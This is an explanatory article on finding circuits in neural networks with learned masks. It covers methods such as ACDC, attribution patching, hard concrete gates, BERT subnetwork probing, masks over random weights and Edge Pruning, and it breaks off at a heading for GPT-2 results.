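# Finding circuits in neural networks by learned masks, in language, vision and speech models

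## What a circuit is and how a mask finds one

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that is enough, by itself, to produce one of the network's behaviours. Looking for circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. A network learns its millions or billions of weights in training, so nobody knows in advance which parts contribute to which behaviour. One way to find out is to freeze the network, attach a trainable on/off gate to each part, and use gradient descent (the procedure that also trained the network) to close every gate that the behaviour does not need. The full set of gates is called a mask, and the parts whose gates stay open form the circuit. Researchers have used learned masks on language models, image classifiers, speech encoders and models that take in both images and text.

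Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the correct next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John passed a drink to" is "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The team named this behaviour indirect object identification (IOI) and traced most of it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. IOI has since become a standard test for methods that look for circuits automatically.

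### The transformer as a graph

Almost every network in this line of work is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments in a text, patches in an image) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that every later block reads from and adds to. The blocks are either attention layers or MLP blocks. An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. The head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the current position. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results (its neurons) through a nonlinear function,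 and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the input of any block is a plain sum of everything that came before. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of block i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

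where y₀ is the token's initial vector and fᵢ is the computation of the block. Each term in the sum is a connection, so the whole model becomes a graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge j → i carries the output of node j to the input of node i, however many layers lie between them. One operation spoils the tidiness a little. Before a block reads the stream, LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the scale depends on all the terms at once. Wang and colleagues ran into this when they measured what single heads contribute to the answer: the final LayerNorm leaves such measurements wrongly scaled. The corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

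Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, split each head into separate query, key and value nodes, which gives about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a finer graph, in which every neuron, every attention channel and every read from or write to a single residual channel is a node, and every nonzero weight is an edge. A neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel then makes three nodes and two edges. Circuits reported in two papers may therefore have the same number of edges but include very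 different amounts of the model's computation.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Testing a circuit means removing everything outside it, but later blocks still need an input in place of what was removed. An ablation is a rule for choosing the replacement vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, and they suspect this is because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes.

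Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays constant, including the offset, so the choice of reference set matters a good deal. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names. That average keeps the information that a name appears at a certain position, but not that one of the names occurs twice.

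Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one contrasting input, often called the corrupted input. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with dates. After "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", a model should favour two-digit numbers above 50. Changing 1950 to 1901 removes the basis for that preference. Replacing activations from the first sentence with those from the second therefore removes the information about 50 and leaves most of the rest intact. The same method works for edges. To ablate the edge from node j to node i, node i receives the corrupted value of node j, and every other edge carries its normal value.

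Conmy and colleagues prefer counterfactual replacement values, arguing that zeros and means push the model into states it would never reach on real inputs. Haider and colleagues add that, in such states, a pruned network may settle on a compensating solution instead of revealing the one it normally uses. But the evidence is mixed. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm did poorly with corrupted inputs and recovered the true circuit perfectly with zeros. A counterfactual also tests only what differs between the two inputs, so a component that does the same thing on both, such as signalling that a year has appeared, will seem irrelevant even if the behaviour depends on it.

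### What makes a circuit a good one

The most common test is output fidelity, or how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's. Many papers call this faithfulness. One measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Another is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI. The circuit found by Wang and colleagues comes within 0.46 of that, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

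*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the usual normalised score, which divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted-input baseline by the full model's gain over the same baseline. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means the circuit does no better than the model on corrupted input. The score works on tidy tasks like IOI. On single multiple-choice exam questions, however, the full model's gain can be tiny, and Wu and Barez show a circuit that scored 2.15 but did not resemble the model. Their replacement score penalises deviation from the full model in either direction and stays between 0 and 1.

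Matching the model is also a different goal from doing the task well. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a mask for accuracy on translating sentences with unfamiliar structure. The masked network got 91.4% of them right and the full model got 47.0%, so the subnetwork does not reproduce the model's behaviour.

A circuit is mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs in the same way as the full model. This is much harder to test than output fidelity, because a circuit found by a trained mask can match the full model's outputs perfectly while computing them in a way the full model does not.

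The test for completeness is the reverse: remove the circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, which is the usual meaning of completeness in work on masks. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model should perform alike after any subset K of the circuit is removed from both. The number of subsets is exponential, so they could only test a sample. Random subsets revealed no problem with their IOI circuit, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

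The last criterion is size, measured as the number or share of nodes or edges kept. Size means little without fidelity, since an empty circuit is the smallest possible and the full model is a perfectly faithful circuit.

### Why nobody tries every circuit

It is infeasible to test every possible circuit and pick the smallest one that scores well, because a model with N nodes has 2^N subsets of nodes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which give about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets. It also has 32,000 edges, and the number of subsets of those has more than 9,000 digits. Practical methods therefore either score components one at a time or train all the gates together.

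Scoring starts from activation patching: run the model on a clean input, overwrite one activation with its value from a corrupted input, and measure how much the output changes. For an edge E and a measure of performance L, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect as

| L(clean input, with E set to its corrupted value) − L(clean input) |.

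Every edge needs a fresh run of the model, which is affordable for thousands of edges and painful for millions.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, turns activation patching into a greedy search:

1. Start with the full graph and a threshold τ, and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn and temporarily replace each with its corrupted value.
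3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Move to the next node, and stop when none remain.

Each test runs on the graph as pruned so far. On the task of continuing a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found every one of them. The order of testing can change the result, though, and Conmy and colleagues had to choose the order of the heads with some care on one task.

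Attribution patching is a much cheaper approximation. Instead of making each replacement, it estimates the effect from the slope of L at the clean activation:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of L with respect to the clean activation).

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges. Syed and colleagues then keep the k edges whose estimates have the largest absolute values.

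On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with true activation patching (R² = 0.27). The rankings still agreed with human-found circuits better than ACDC's results did on two of three tasks. The method fails when L is the KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. A later refinement, which Wu and Barez use as their baseline, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

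Even with better slopes, separate scores have a deeper problem, which is that they don't account for how edges interact. Wu and Barez point out that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough for the model to get the right answer. Performance stays the same if one is removed but drops by 1 if both are. Activation patching removes one head at a time from an otherwise intact model, so it gives each of these heads a score of 0. A circuit built from the highest-scoring heads therefore contains neither of them and cannot do the task.

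Now judge whole circuits instead, and charge 0.1 for every head kept:

| Heads kept | Cost in output | Charge for size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One, either of them | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Keeping one head is best, but the objective is the same for either one, so a trained mask has to break the tie. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two gates are open. The expected total is (1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.1(p + q), and its slope with respect to p is 0.1 − (1 − q). Opening the first gate further therefore lowers the total as long as the second is open less than 90% of the time, and the same is true with the gates swapped. Two gates that start out nearly equal rise together towards 0.9, where their balance is unstable. Any small difference between them then grows until one gate is fully open and the other is shut.

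Conmy and colleagues reproduced this situation in a one-layer transformer with two heads and an MLP block that computes a logical OR. A gradient score closely related to attribution patching found neither head, and a trained mask found one, along with some unnecessary nodes. ACDC also kept one head. It removed the first head it tested because doing so did not affect the output, but the model then needed the second.

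Chen and colleagues generalise the example by describing circuits as combinations of AND gates, where a node needs all of its inputs, OR gates, where any one input is enough, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes its share. The smallest circuit with the best output fidelity keeps every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. Which OR input survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in a trained mask. Such a circuit also fails the completeness test, because if the surviving head is removed from the full model, the other one still gives the right answer.

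To address this, Chen and colleagues both corrupt parts of a clean run and restore clean activations in a corrupted run. Restoring either head of the redundant pair brings the answer back, so both score highly. The method still needs the corrupting direction for AND gates, where restoring only one of the two necessary inputs has no effect. They found circuits under 30 random seeds and measured how many edges differed between runs. For circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, adding the second direction reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for trained masks and about 22 for ACDC. Output fidelity hardly changed, as one would expect if the extra edges were redundant.

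Real models contain redundant parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that the model learned to cope with such losses because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. A circuit from a single run of a mask is therefore best read as one sufficient set of parts among possibly several.

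### Training all the gates together

The table above is a small instance of the objective behind learned masks. In general form it is

loss = distance between the full model's output and the circuit's output + λ × expected number of open gates,

averaged over a set of example inputs. The weights of the network stay frozen and only the gates change. A gate m blends the normal activation of its component with whatever the chosen ablation supplies:

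m × (normal activation) + (1 − m) × (replacement activation).

At m = 1 the component works as usual, and at m = 0 it is removed. The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping a component. Raising λ gives smaller circuits and lower fidelity, and researchers usually train a series of masks with different values of λ.

Each term varies between papers. The distance is often a KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues use the task loss instead, and Haider and colleagues combine a KL term with one that rewards a clear margin between the right answer and a distractor. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target size and adjust the size penalty during training until the mask approaches that target.

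The advantage of the joint objective is that each gate receives its gradient while other gates are partly or wholly closed, so a component's value depends on which other components remain. Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps instead of a single backward pass, but on GPT-2 the resulting circuits tend to be smaller at the same fidelity.

The second term is hard to optimise because the number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. If each gate can be any number between 0 and 1 and the penalty is on their sum, training can settle on a mask with many gates at 0.3. A network with every activation at 30% strength may behave quite differently after the gates are rounded. The gates therefore need to be exactly 0 or exactly 1 for some of training, while still passing on a gradient.

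### The hard concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this problem in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. They wanted to shrink networks rather than find circuits, and they trained the weights and gates together. Work on circuits adopted their gate but froze the weights.

Each of their hard concrete gates has one trainable number, its location log α, and uses four operations to draw a new random value at every training step.

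1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A larger log α pushes s towards 1. The temperature β controls how strongly s bunches up near the two ends; 0.66 is a common setting.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2 × s − 0.1.
4. Clip it, so that everything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

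When log α = 0 and β = 0.66, a draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.5, and the gate is half open. A draw of u = 0.1 gives s of about 0.03, which stretches to about −0.06 and clips to 0. A draw of u = 0.9 gives s of about 0.97, which stretches to about 1.06 and clips to 1.

When a draw lands strictly between 0 and 1, the gradient of the output term passes through these formulas to log α. A draw clipped to 0 or 1 passes no gradient from this term, but the next draw may land in between. The randomness also avoids the problem that KL divergence causes for attribution patching, because partly closing some gates moves the network away from the point where the gradient is zero.

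The size term needs no sampling at all. A gate is nonzero when s exceeds 0.1/1.2, and working back through the sigmoid gives an exact probability:

P(gate is nonzero) = sigmoid(log α − β × log(0.1/1.1)).

With β = 0.66, the probability that a gate is open is sigmoid(log α + 1.58). This is about 0.83 for a location (log α) of 0 and about 0.20 for a location of −3. Adding these probabilities over all gates gives the expected number of open gates. This sum is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it. A gate with location 0 is exactly 0 on about 17% of draws and exactly 1 on another 17%.

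After training, the noise must be removed and every gate set to 0 or 1. Haider and colleagues keep a component if its log α is above −1.58, where the gate is as likely to be zero as not. This keeps the gate at 0 and removes the one at −3. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise by replacing s with sigmoid(log α) before the stretch and the clip. The result can be a fraction, and rounding it at 0.5 keeps only gates with log α above 0. The first rule would therefore keep a gate at −1, while the second would remove it. The choice of rule hardly matters if training has driven most gates far from both thresholds. Otherwise, the reported size of a circuit depends partly on the rule, and the fidelity worth reporting is that of the rounded circuit.

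### Gumbel-sigmoid gates and the straight-through estimator

A gate that uses only the first two moves above, without the stretch and the clip, is what Louizos and colleagues call a binary concrete gate. Many papers call it a Gumbel-sigmoid gate, because log u − log(1 − u) has the same distribution as the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution. This gate is simpler, and every draw passes on some gradient, but it never reaches 0. A gate at 0.02 still lets through 2% of its component's signal, and thousands of nearly closed gates can leak enough information to sustain a behaviour that fails once the gates are rounded. Lowering the temperature pushes the draws closer to 0 and 1, which reduces the leak but makes the gradients less steady. The natural quantity for the size term is the probability that a draw rounds up to 1, which is sigmoid(log α).

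The straight-through estimator instead makes each gate a hard switch from the start. In the version used by Gao and colleagues, each gate has a trainable number τ, and in the forward pass the gate is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of this step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so ordinary gradient descent would never change τ. They therefore substitute the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass. Training then always evaluates a real circuit, in which no gate is partly open and none needs rounding afterwards. Louizos and colleagues object that the gradient is biased, since it belongs to a function that the network did not compute, and a biased gradient can steer the mask away from the best circuit even with unlimited data. Some researchers combine the two approaches by rounding a Gumbel-sigmoid sample in the forward pass and passing the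 gradient back through the unrounded value.

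## Subnetwork probing in BERT and masks over random weights

Researchers were training masks over frozen networks by 2019, four years before ACDC. Much of the early interest came from researchers studying what language models learn about grammar. They usually used a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of each word, such as its part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe does well, the vectors presumably encode the property. But a probe is also a trained network, so it may have learned the task from its own training examples.

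Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict parts of speech, and then trained the same probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that is the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned random tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden layer therefore barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much more able to memorise.

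Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with a wide gap between the two scores. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead preferred the more accurate probe even if its gap was small, since a weak probe can miss what the vectors contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task's random tags drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so this accuracy depends partly on the model and not only on the probe.

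### Removing parts of BERT

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, removed parts of the model instead of adding a hidden layer on top. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer with 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. They froze its weights and attached hard concrete gates, which set the weights they controlled to zero when closed. By default, one gate controlled all the weights of a neuron. A small output head, trained along with the gates, turned BERT's final vectors into labels. The size penalty λ was zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half, and then stayed constant.

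BERT has no part-of-speech output for a circuit to match, so Cao and colleagues trained the mask for accuracy on human labels rather than for matching the model's own output. The resulting subnetwork can do a task with the help of a new head. This is a looser notion than a circuit for something the model already does.

The experiments compared subnetwork probing with an MLP probe with one hidden layer on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically), and named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations). Both probes were also tested on two altered versions of BERT. One had a randomly reset encoder but kept its trained word embeddings, and the other had random weights throughout. Fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, gives an indication of achievable performance.

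| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
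| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

On trained BERT the mask beats the MLP probe on every task, by ten points in parsing. Cao and colleagues also say that the mask scores lower than the MLP on random models, which would mean that it is worse at learning tasks by itself. The results support this only in part. In part-of-speech tagging the mask scores slightly higher than the MLP on both reset models, and the only large difference that supports the claim is on named entities with everything reset. The results do support the weaker claim that resetting the encoder lowers the mask's score more than the MLP's. The mask loses 5.9, 32.6 and 19.9 points on the three tasks, and the MLP loses 3.7, 22.6 and 15.5.

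The reset models also show that some of the scores mean little without a baseline. With a random encoder, a mask still gets 87.5% of the parts of speech right, because the embeddings identify each word and most words have one usual tag. Only the further six points or so that pretrained BERT gains are evidence of anything its encoder learned.

Cao and colleagues then compared the probes by complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down the probe's parameters. A gate is open or closed, so it takes one bit, while an MLP parameter is a real number, which they counted as anywhere from 1 to 32 bits. They varied the mask's complexity by tying weights together, from one gate per weight to one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, and the MLP's by restricting the rank of its hidden layer. The mask was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when they counted each MLP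 parameter as only 1 bit. With just 72 bits, the mask still did well on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. The count excludes the trainable output head, so the mask probe learns more than those 72 bits.

The masks also show where in BERT each ability is located. Most of the surviving weights for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for parsing were in lower layers than those for named entities. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer. In BERT with a reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order is good evidence about the trained model, perhaps better than the accuracies.

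### One mask for each subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation), and whether it uses the same weights when it has to perform one function twice (reuse).

They first trained a network on a full task and froze it. Then they trained a separate mask for each subtask, with a Gumbel-sigmoid gate on every weight, rounded in the forward pass. They masked weights instead of neurons because two functions can pass signals through the same neuron while using different weights to compute them. To set the size penalty, they trained a mask on the full task and raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall. They mostly relied on accuracy under a mask, or under its inverse, which removes exactly the weights that the subtask needs.

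The test for specialisation used a network that adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input. With the addition mask, a feedforward network still added perfectly but got 0% of the multiplications right, giving the sum even when the extra input specified multiplication. But the separation was far from complete. Removing the multiplication weights cut addition accuracy to 20%, and the two operations shared many weights near the input and output.

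To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could have computed both sums, but the networks learned two. Removing all the weights for the first sum left a feedforward network with 20% accuracy on that sum and 94% on the second. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps, got 2% and 100%. To check that the method could detect reuse, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers had no information about which sum they were computing. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

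However, when they inverted the masks in only the hidden layers and left the input and output layers whole, the network did both sums with about 90% accuracy. It apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the job, like the redundant attention heads described earlier.

They found a similar lack of reuse in transformers and LSTMs that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. A mask trained on some combinations of commands removed weights needed for other combinations, although the same rules govern both.

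The image experiments used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all the classes and ten more with one class left out each time. They kept the output layer intact so the network could still predict the missing class. In a small network, accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue. Csordás and colleagues interpreted these results as showing that the network relies heavily on class-specific weights. But training a mask without aeroplanes also favours removing aeroplane detectors, since every "aeroplane" answer during training is a mistake. Removing the cat detectors improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa,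 so part of the drop may come from the mask learning to avoid the missing class.

### Masks over weights that nobody trained

All these experiments assume that a mask reveals something already present in the network. Two papers from 2019 cast doubt on that assumption. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left every weight at its random starting value and trained only the gates. An untrained network scores at chance, which is 10% on both of their image datasets. The masked networks reached 95.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. A deeper network reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10 when Zhou and colleagues gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude, with random signs, and rescaled them according to how many the mask kept. Ordinary training of that network gave 78.3%.

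Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder benchmark. They gave each weight a trainable score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and passed gradients to the scores with a straight-through estimator. A masked random Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 about the size of the subnetwork. This result also depended on using weights of equal magnitude; with normally distributed weights, accuracy was 68.0%.

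Masks over random weights also work in transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, translated German into English by applying a single random layer repeatedly, with a different mask each time. The table gives their score in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Source | Task | Masked random weights | Same type of network, trained |
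|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | German to English | 29.45 BLEU | 34.66 BLEU |

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of subnetworks. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network. With S subnetworks, the probability that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so it is an intuition rather than a proof. The explanation fits the finding that masks on random networks work best when they keep between 30% and 70% of the weights, since the number of subsets is largest when half the weights are kept.

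Good performance by a masked subnetwork therefore does not prove that the ability came from the model's original training. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, and the gates can store information from the examples used to train them. Researchers can control for this by training the same kind of mask on the same architecture with random weights, and counting only the difference in performance as evidence about the trained model. The reset versions of BERT are such a control.

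Measuring a mask's complexity in bits helps show when the danger is greatest. A mask with 72 gates can store very little information, while a mask over every weight of a Wide ResNet-50 has tens of millions of gates. Masks over whole attention heads are therefore less suspect than masks over single weights, and circuits that keep a tiny fraction of a network are less suspect than those that keep half.

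Csordás and colleagues knew of Zhou's result and tested whether their own masks had changed what the networks compute. They masked only about half of a network's layers, reasoning that the two halves would no longer work together if the mask had created a new computation. Accuracy fell only slightly, except in a very large feedforward network on the double addition task, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others. They also point out that they trained the masks on examples the network could already solve, so the easiest way to reach a low loss was to keep the existing solution. This is reassuring for their experiments, but much less so for a mask that has to do something the full model cannot.

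Comparisons with untrained models also matter outside work on masks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which are used to split a model's activations into features that people can describe. A standard score for the quality of those descriptions was similar for trained and random models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning the comparison with a randomised network into a formal hypothesis test for interpretability findings in general.

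### What later work kept

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, kept the mask and dropped the trained output head. Circuit probing starts from a guess that some attention or MLP block computes a particular variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It has three steps:

1. Train a mask over the neurons of that block so that its outputs form clusters, one for each value of the variable.
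2. Store one example output per value, and label new outputs by the nearest stored example.
3. Remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour suffers.

They tried this on a small transformer that computes (a² + b) mod 113, which requires a² but not b². Ordinary probes, linear and nonlinear, recovered b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing got 54.9%, where chance is 50%. Circuit probing also passed a version of the untrained control. Its accuracy on a² started low and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, well before the model could solve new examples reliably. The ordinary probes recovered a² almost from the beginning. The third step was less dependable, because removing the supposed circuit for b² also wrecked the model's performance.

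In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the attention block of layer 6. When they removed it, the model became much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". Removing random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit did no harm, so the damage did not come from the number of neurons lost. The researchers did not find an agreement circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, but caution that their method cannot show that a computation is absent.

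Others used masks to improve a model. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues to find subnetworks of image classifiers that rely less on misleading cues, such as a desert background in pictures of camels. If the goal is a better classifier, it hardly matters whether it already existed in the network or the mask created it.

It matters a great deal for the 2025 study by Kumon and Yanaka, which applied the original method of Cao and colleagues to a small translation model. In the model's training data, phrases like "on the table" only ever described direct objects. The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, and a mask trained on other sentences of this new kind raised accuracy from 47.0% to 91.4%. With phrases attached to subjects, accuracy rose from 0% to 57%, though it varied widely between runs.

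Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's internal vectors. Erasing everything about how words group into phrases brought accuracy on indirect objects close to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects lowered accuracy much less than it would have if the subnetwork followed a general rule, so they concluded that it relies partly on some other solution.

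They take this subnetwork to be already present in the model, citing the low complexity of the probe. But their masks act on single weights and keep roughly 50 to 70% of them in most layers, the range in which masks over random networks work best. Training did contribute, since masks learned on later checkpoints gave better subnetworks, up to the last epoch. Learning a mask on the untrained model would show how much of the 91.4% came from the gates.

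## Edge Pruning: masks over connections in GPT-2 and CodeLlama

A gate on a weight can only keep the trained value or set it to zero, but a gate on an activation can replace it with any value, including the one from a corrupted input. Researchers can therefore choose which information to remove. In their 2020 work on differentiable masking, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to close gates on input words that were unnecessary for a prediction, and replaced each removed word with a learned constant vector.

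Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the gates on the connections between components. An edge mask needs far fewer gates than a mask over single weights, so it has less capacity to encode a solution of its own. Conmy and colleagues had already tried masks over whole nodes, which did worse than ACDC. A node mask is less precise because removing a head cuts all of its connections at once, while an edge mask can let a head's output reach one later head and not another.

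### A gate on every connection

In Edge Pruning, the output of node i is

yᵢ = fᵢ( Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ] ),

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes j. Here yⱼ is the output of node j in the pruned model, ỹⱼ is its output when the full model reads the corrupted input, and zⱼᵢ is a hard concrete gate on the edge from j to i.

This formula doesn't fit the usual way of running a transformer, in which every block reads the same running sum. Suppose the edge from head A to head B is open and the edge from head A to MLP block C is closed. B must receive A's normal output and C must receive A's corrupted output, so they can't read the same sum. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store the output of every earlier node separately and compute a new weighted sum for each node that reads from the stream. By the last layer of GPT-2 small, they store 157 vectors per token (the initial vector and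 the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) instead of one. The extra memory matters little for GPT-2 but a lot for larger models.

To control the size of the circuit, they add a penalty to the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share. Gradient descent changes the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. While the circuit is still larger than the target, λ₁ keeps growing and so does the pressure to close gates. On GPT-2 the target rises steadily from 0 during the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The mask usually settles a little short of it, so Bhaskar and colleagues set some targets as high as 1.1, even though nobody can remove 110% of the edges.

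With edge gates alone, training often got stuck at large circuits. The researchers added a second gate for each node and multiplied it into the gates of all the node's outgoing edges, so training can discard a useless head all at once.

To round the gates, Bhaskar and colleagues take the average gate value as the share of edges to keep, then search for the threshold that keeps exactly that share. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants a circuit of a particular size can pick a different threshold.

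### Three benchmark tasks

Most comparisons of circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 use the same few tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** This is the task from the sentence about Mary and John. The score is the logit difference between the two names.
- **Greater-than.** The model should complete a range of years such as "1743 to 17" with a later year. The score is the total probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones.
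- **Gendered pronouns.** After "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she". The score is again a logit difference.

A circuit that always answers 99 does very well on the greater-than score. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also compared the ten years just after the starting year with the ten just before it, which rewards a sharp cut-off in the right place. They made corrupted inputs by swapping in the name or year from another example with the same template.

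They also used separate examples for training and testing. Earlier researchers had tested circuits on the same examples they used to find them, but a trained mask with thousands of gates could overfit those examples.

### Results on GPT-2

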